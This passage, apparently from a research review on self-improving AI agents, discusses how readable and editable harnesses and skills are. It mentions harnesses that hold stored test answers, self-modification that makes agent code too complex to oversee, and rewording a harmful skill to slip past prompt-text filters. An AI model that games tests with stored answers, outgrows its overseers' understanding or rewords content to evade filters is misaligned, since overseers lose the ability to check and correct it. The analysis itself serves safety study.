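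Unlike weights, artifacts are easy for people to read and edit. Lee and colleagues point out that if a harness contains stored answers to test questions, a reader can see them in the code. Yang and colleagues expect that a specialist could review one of their skills in minutes. Reading is less useful for predicting a skill's effect, since GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at judging which of two skills would work better. *Darwin Godel Machine* also warns that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex for people to understand and oversee.

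Copies of a harmful skill remain after a registry removes it, so the developer of a private model could try to block the skill by searching prompts for its text. That would catch exact copies, but a user could reword the skill, and reworded skills usually keep most of their effect.
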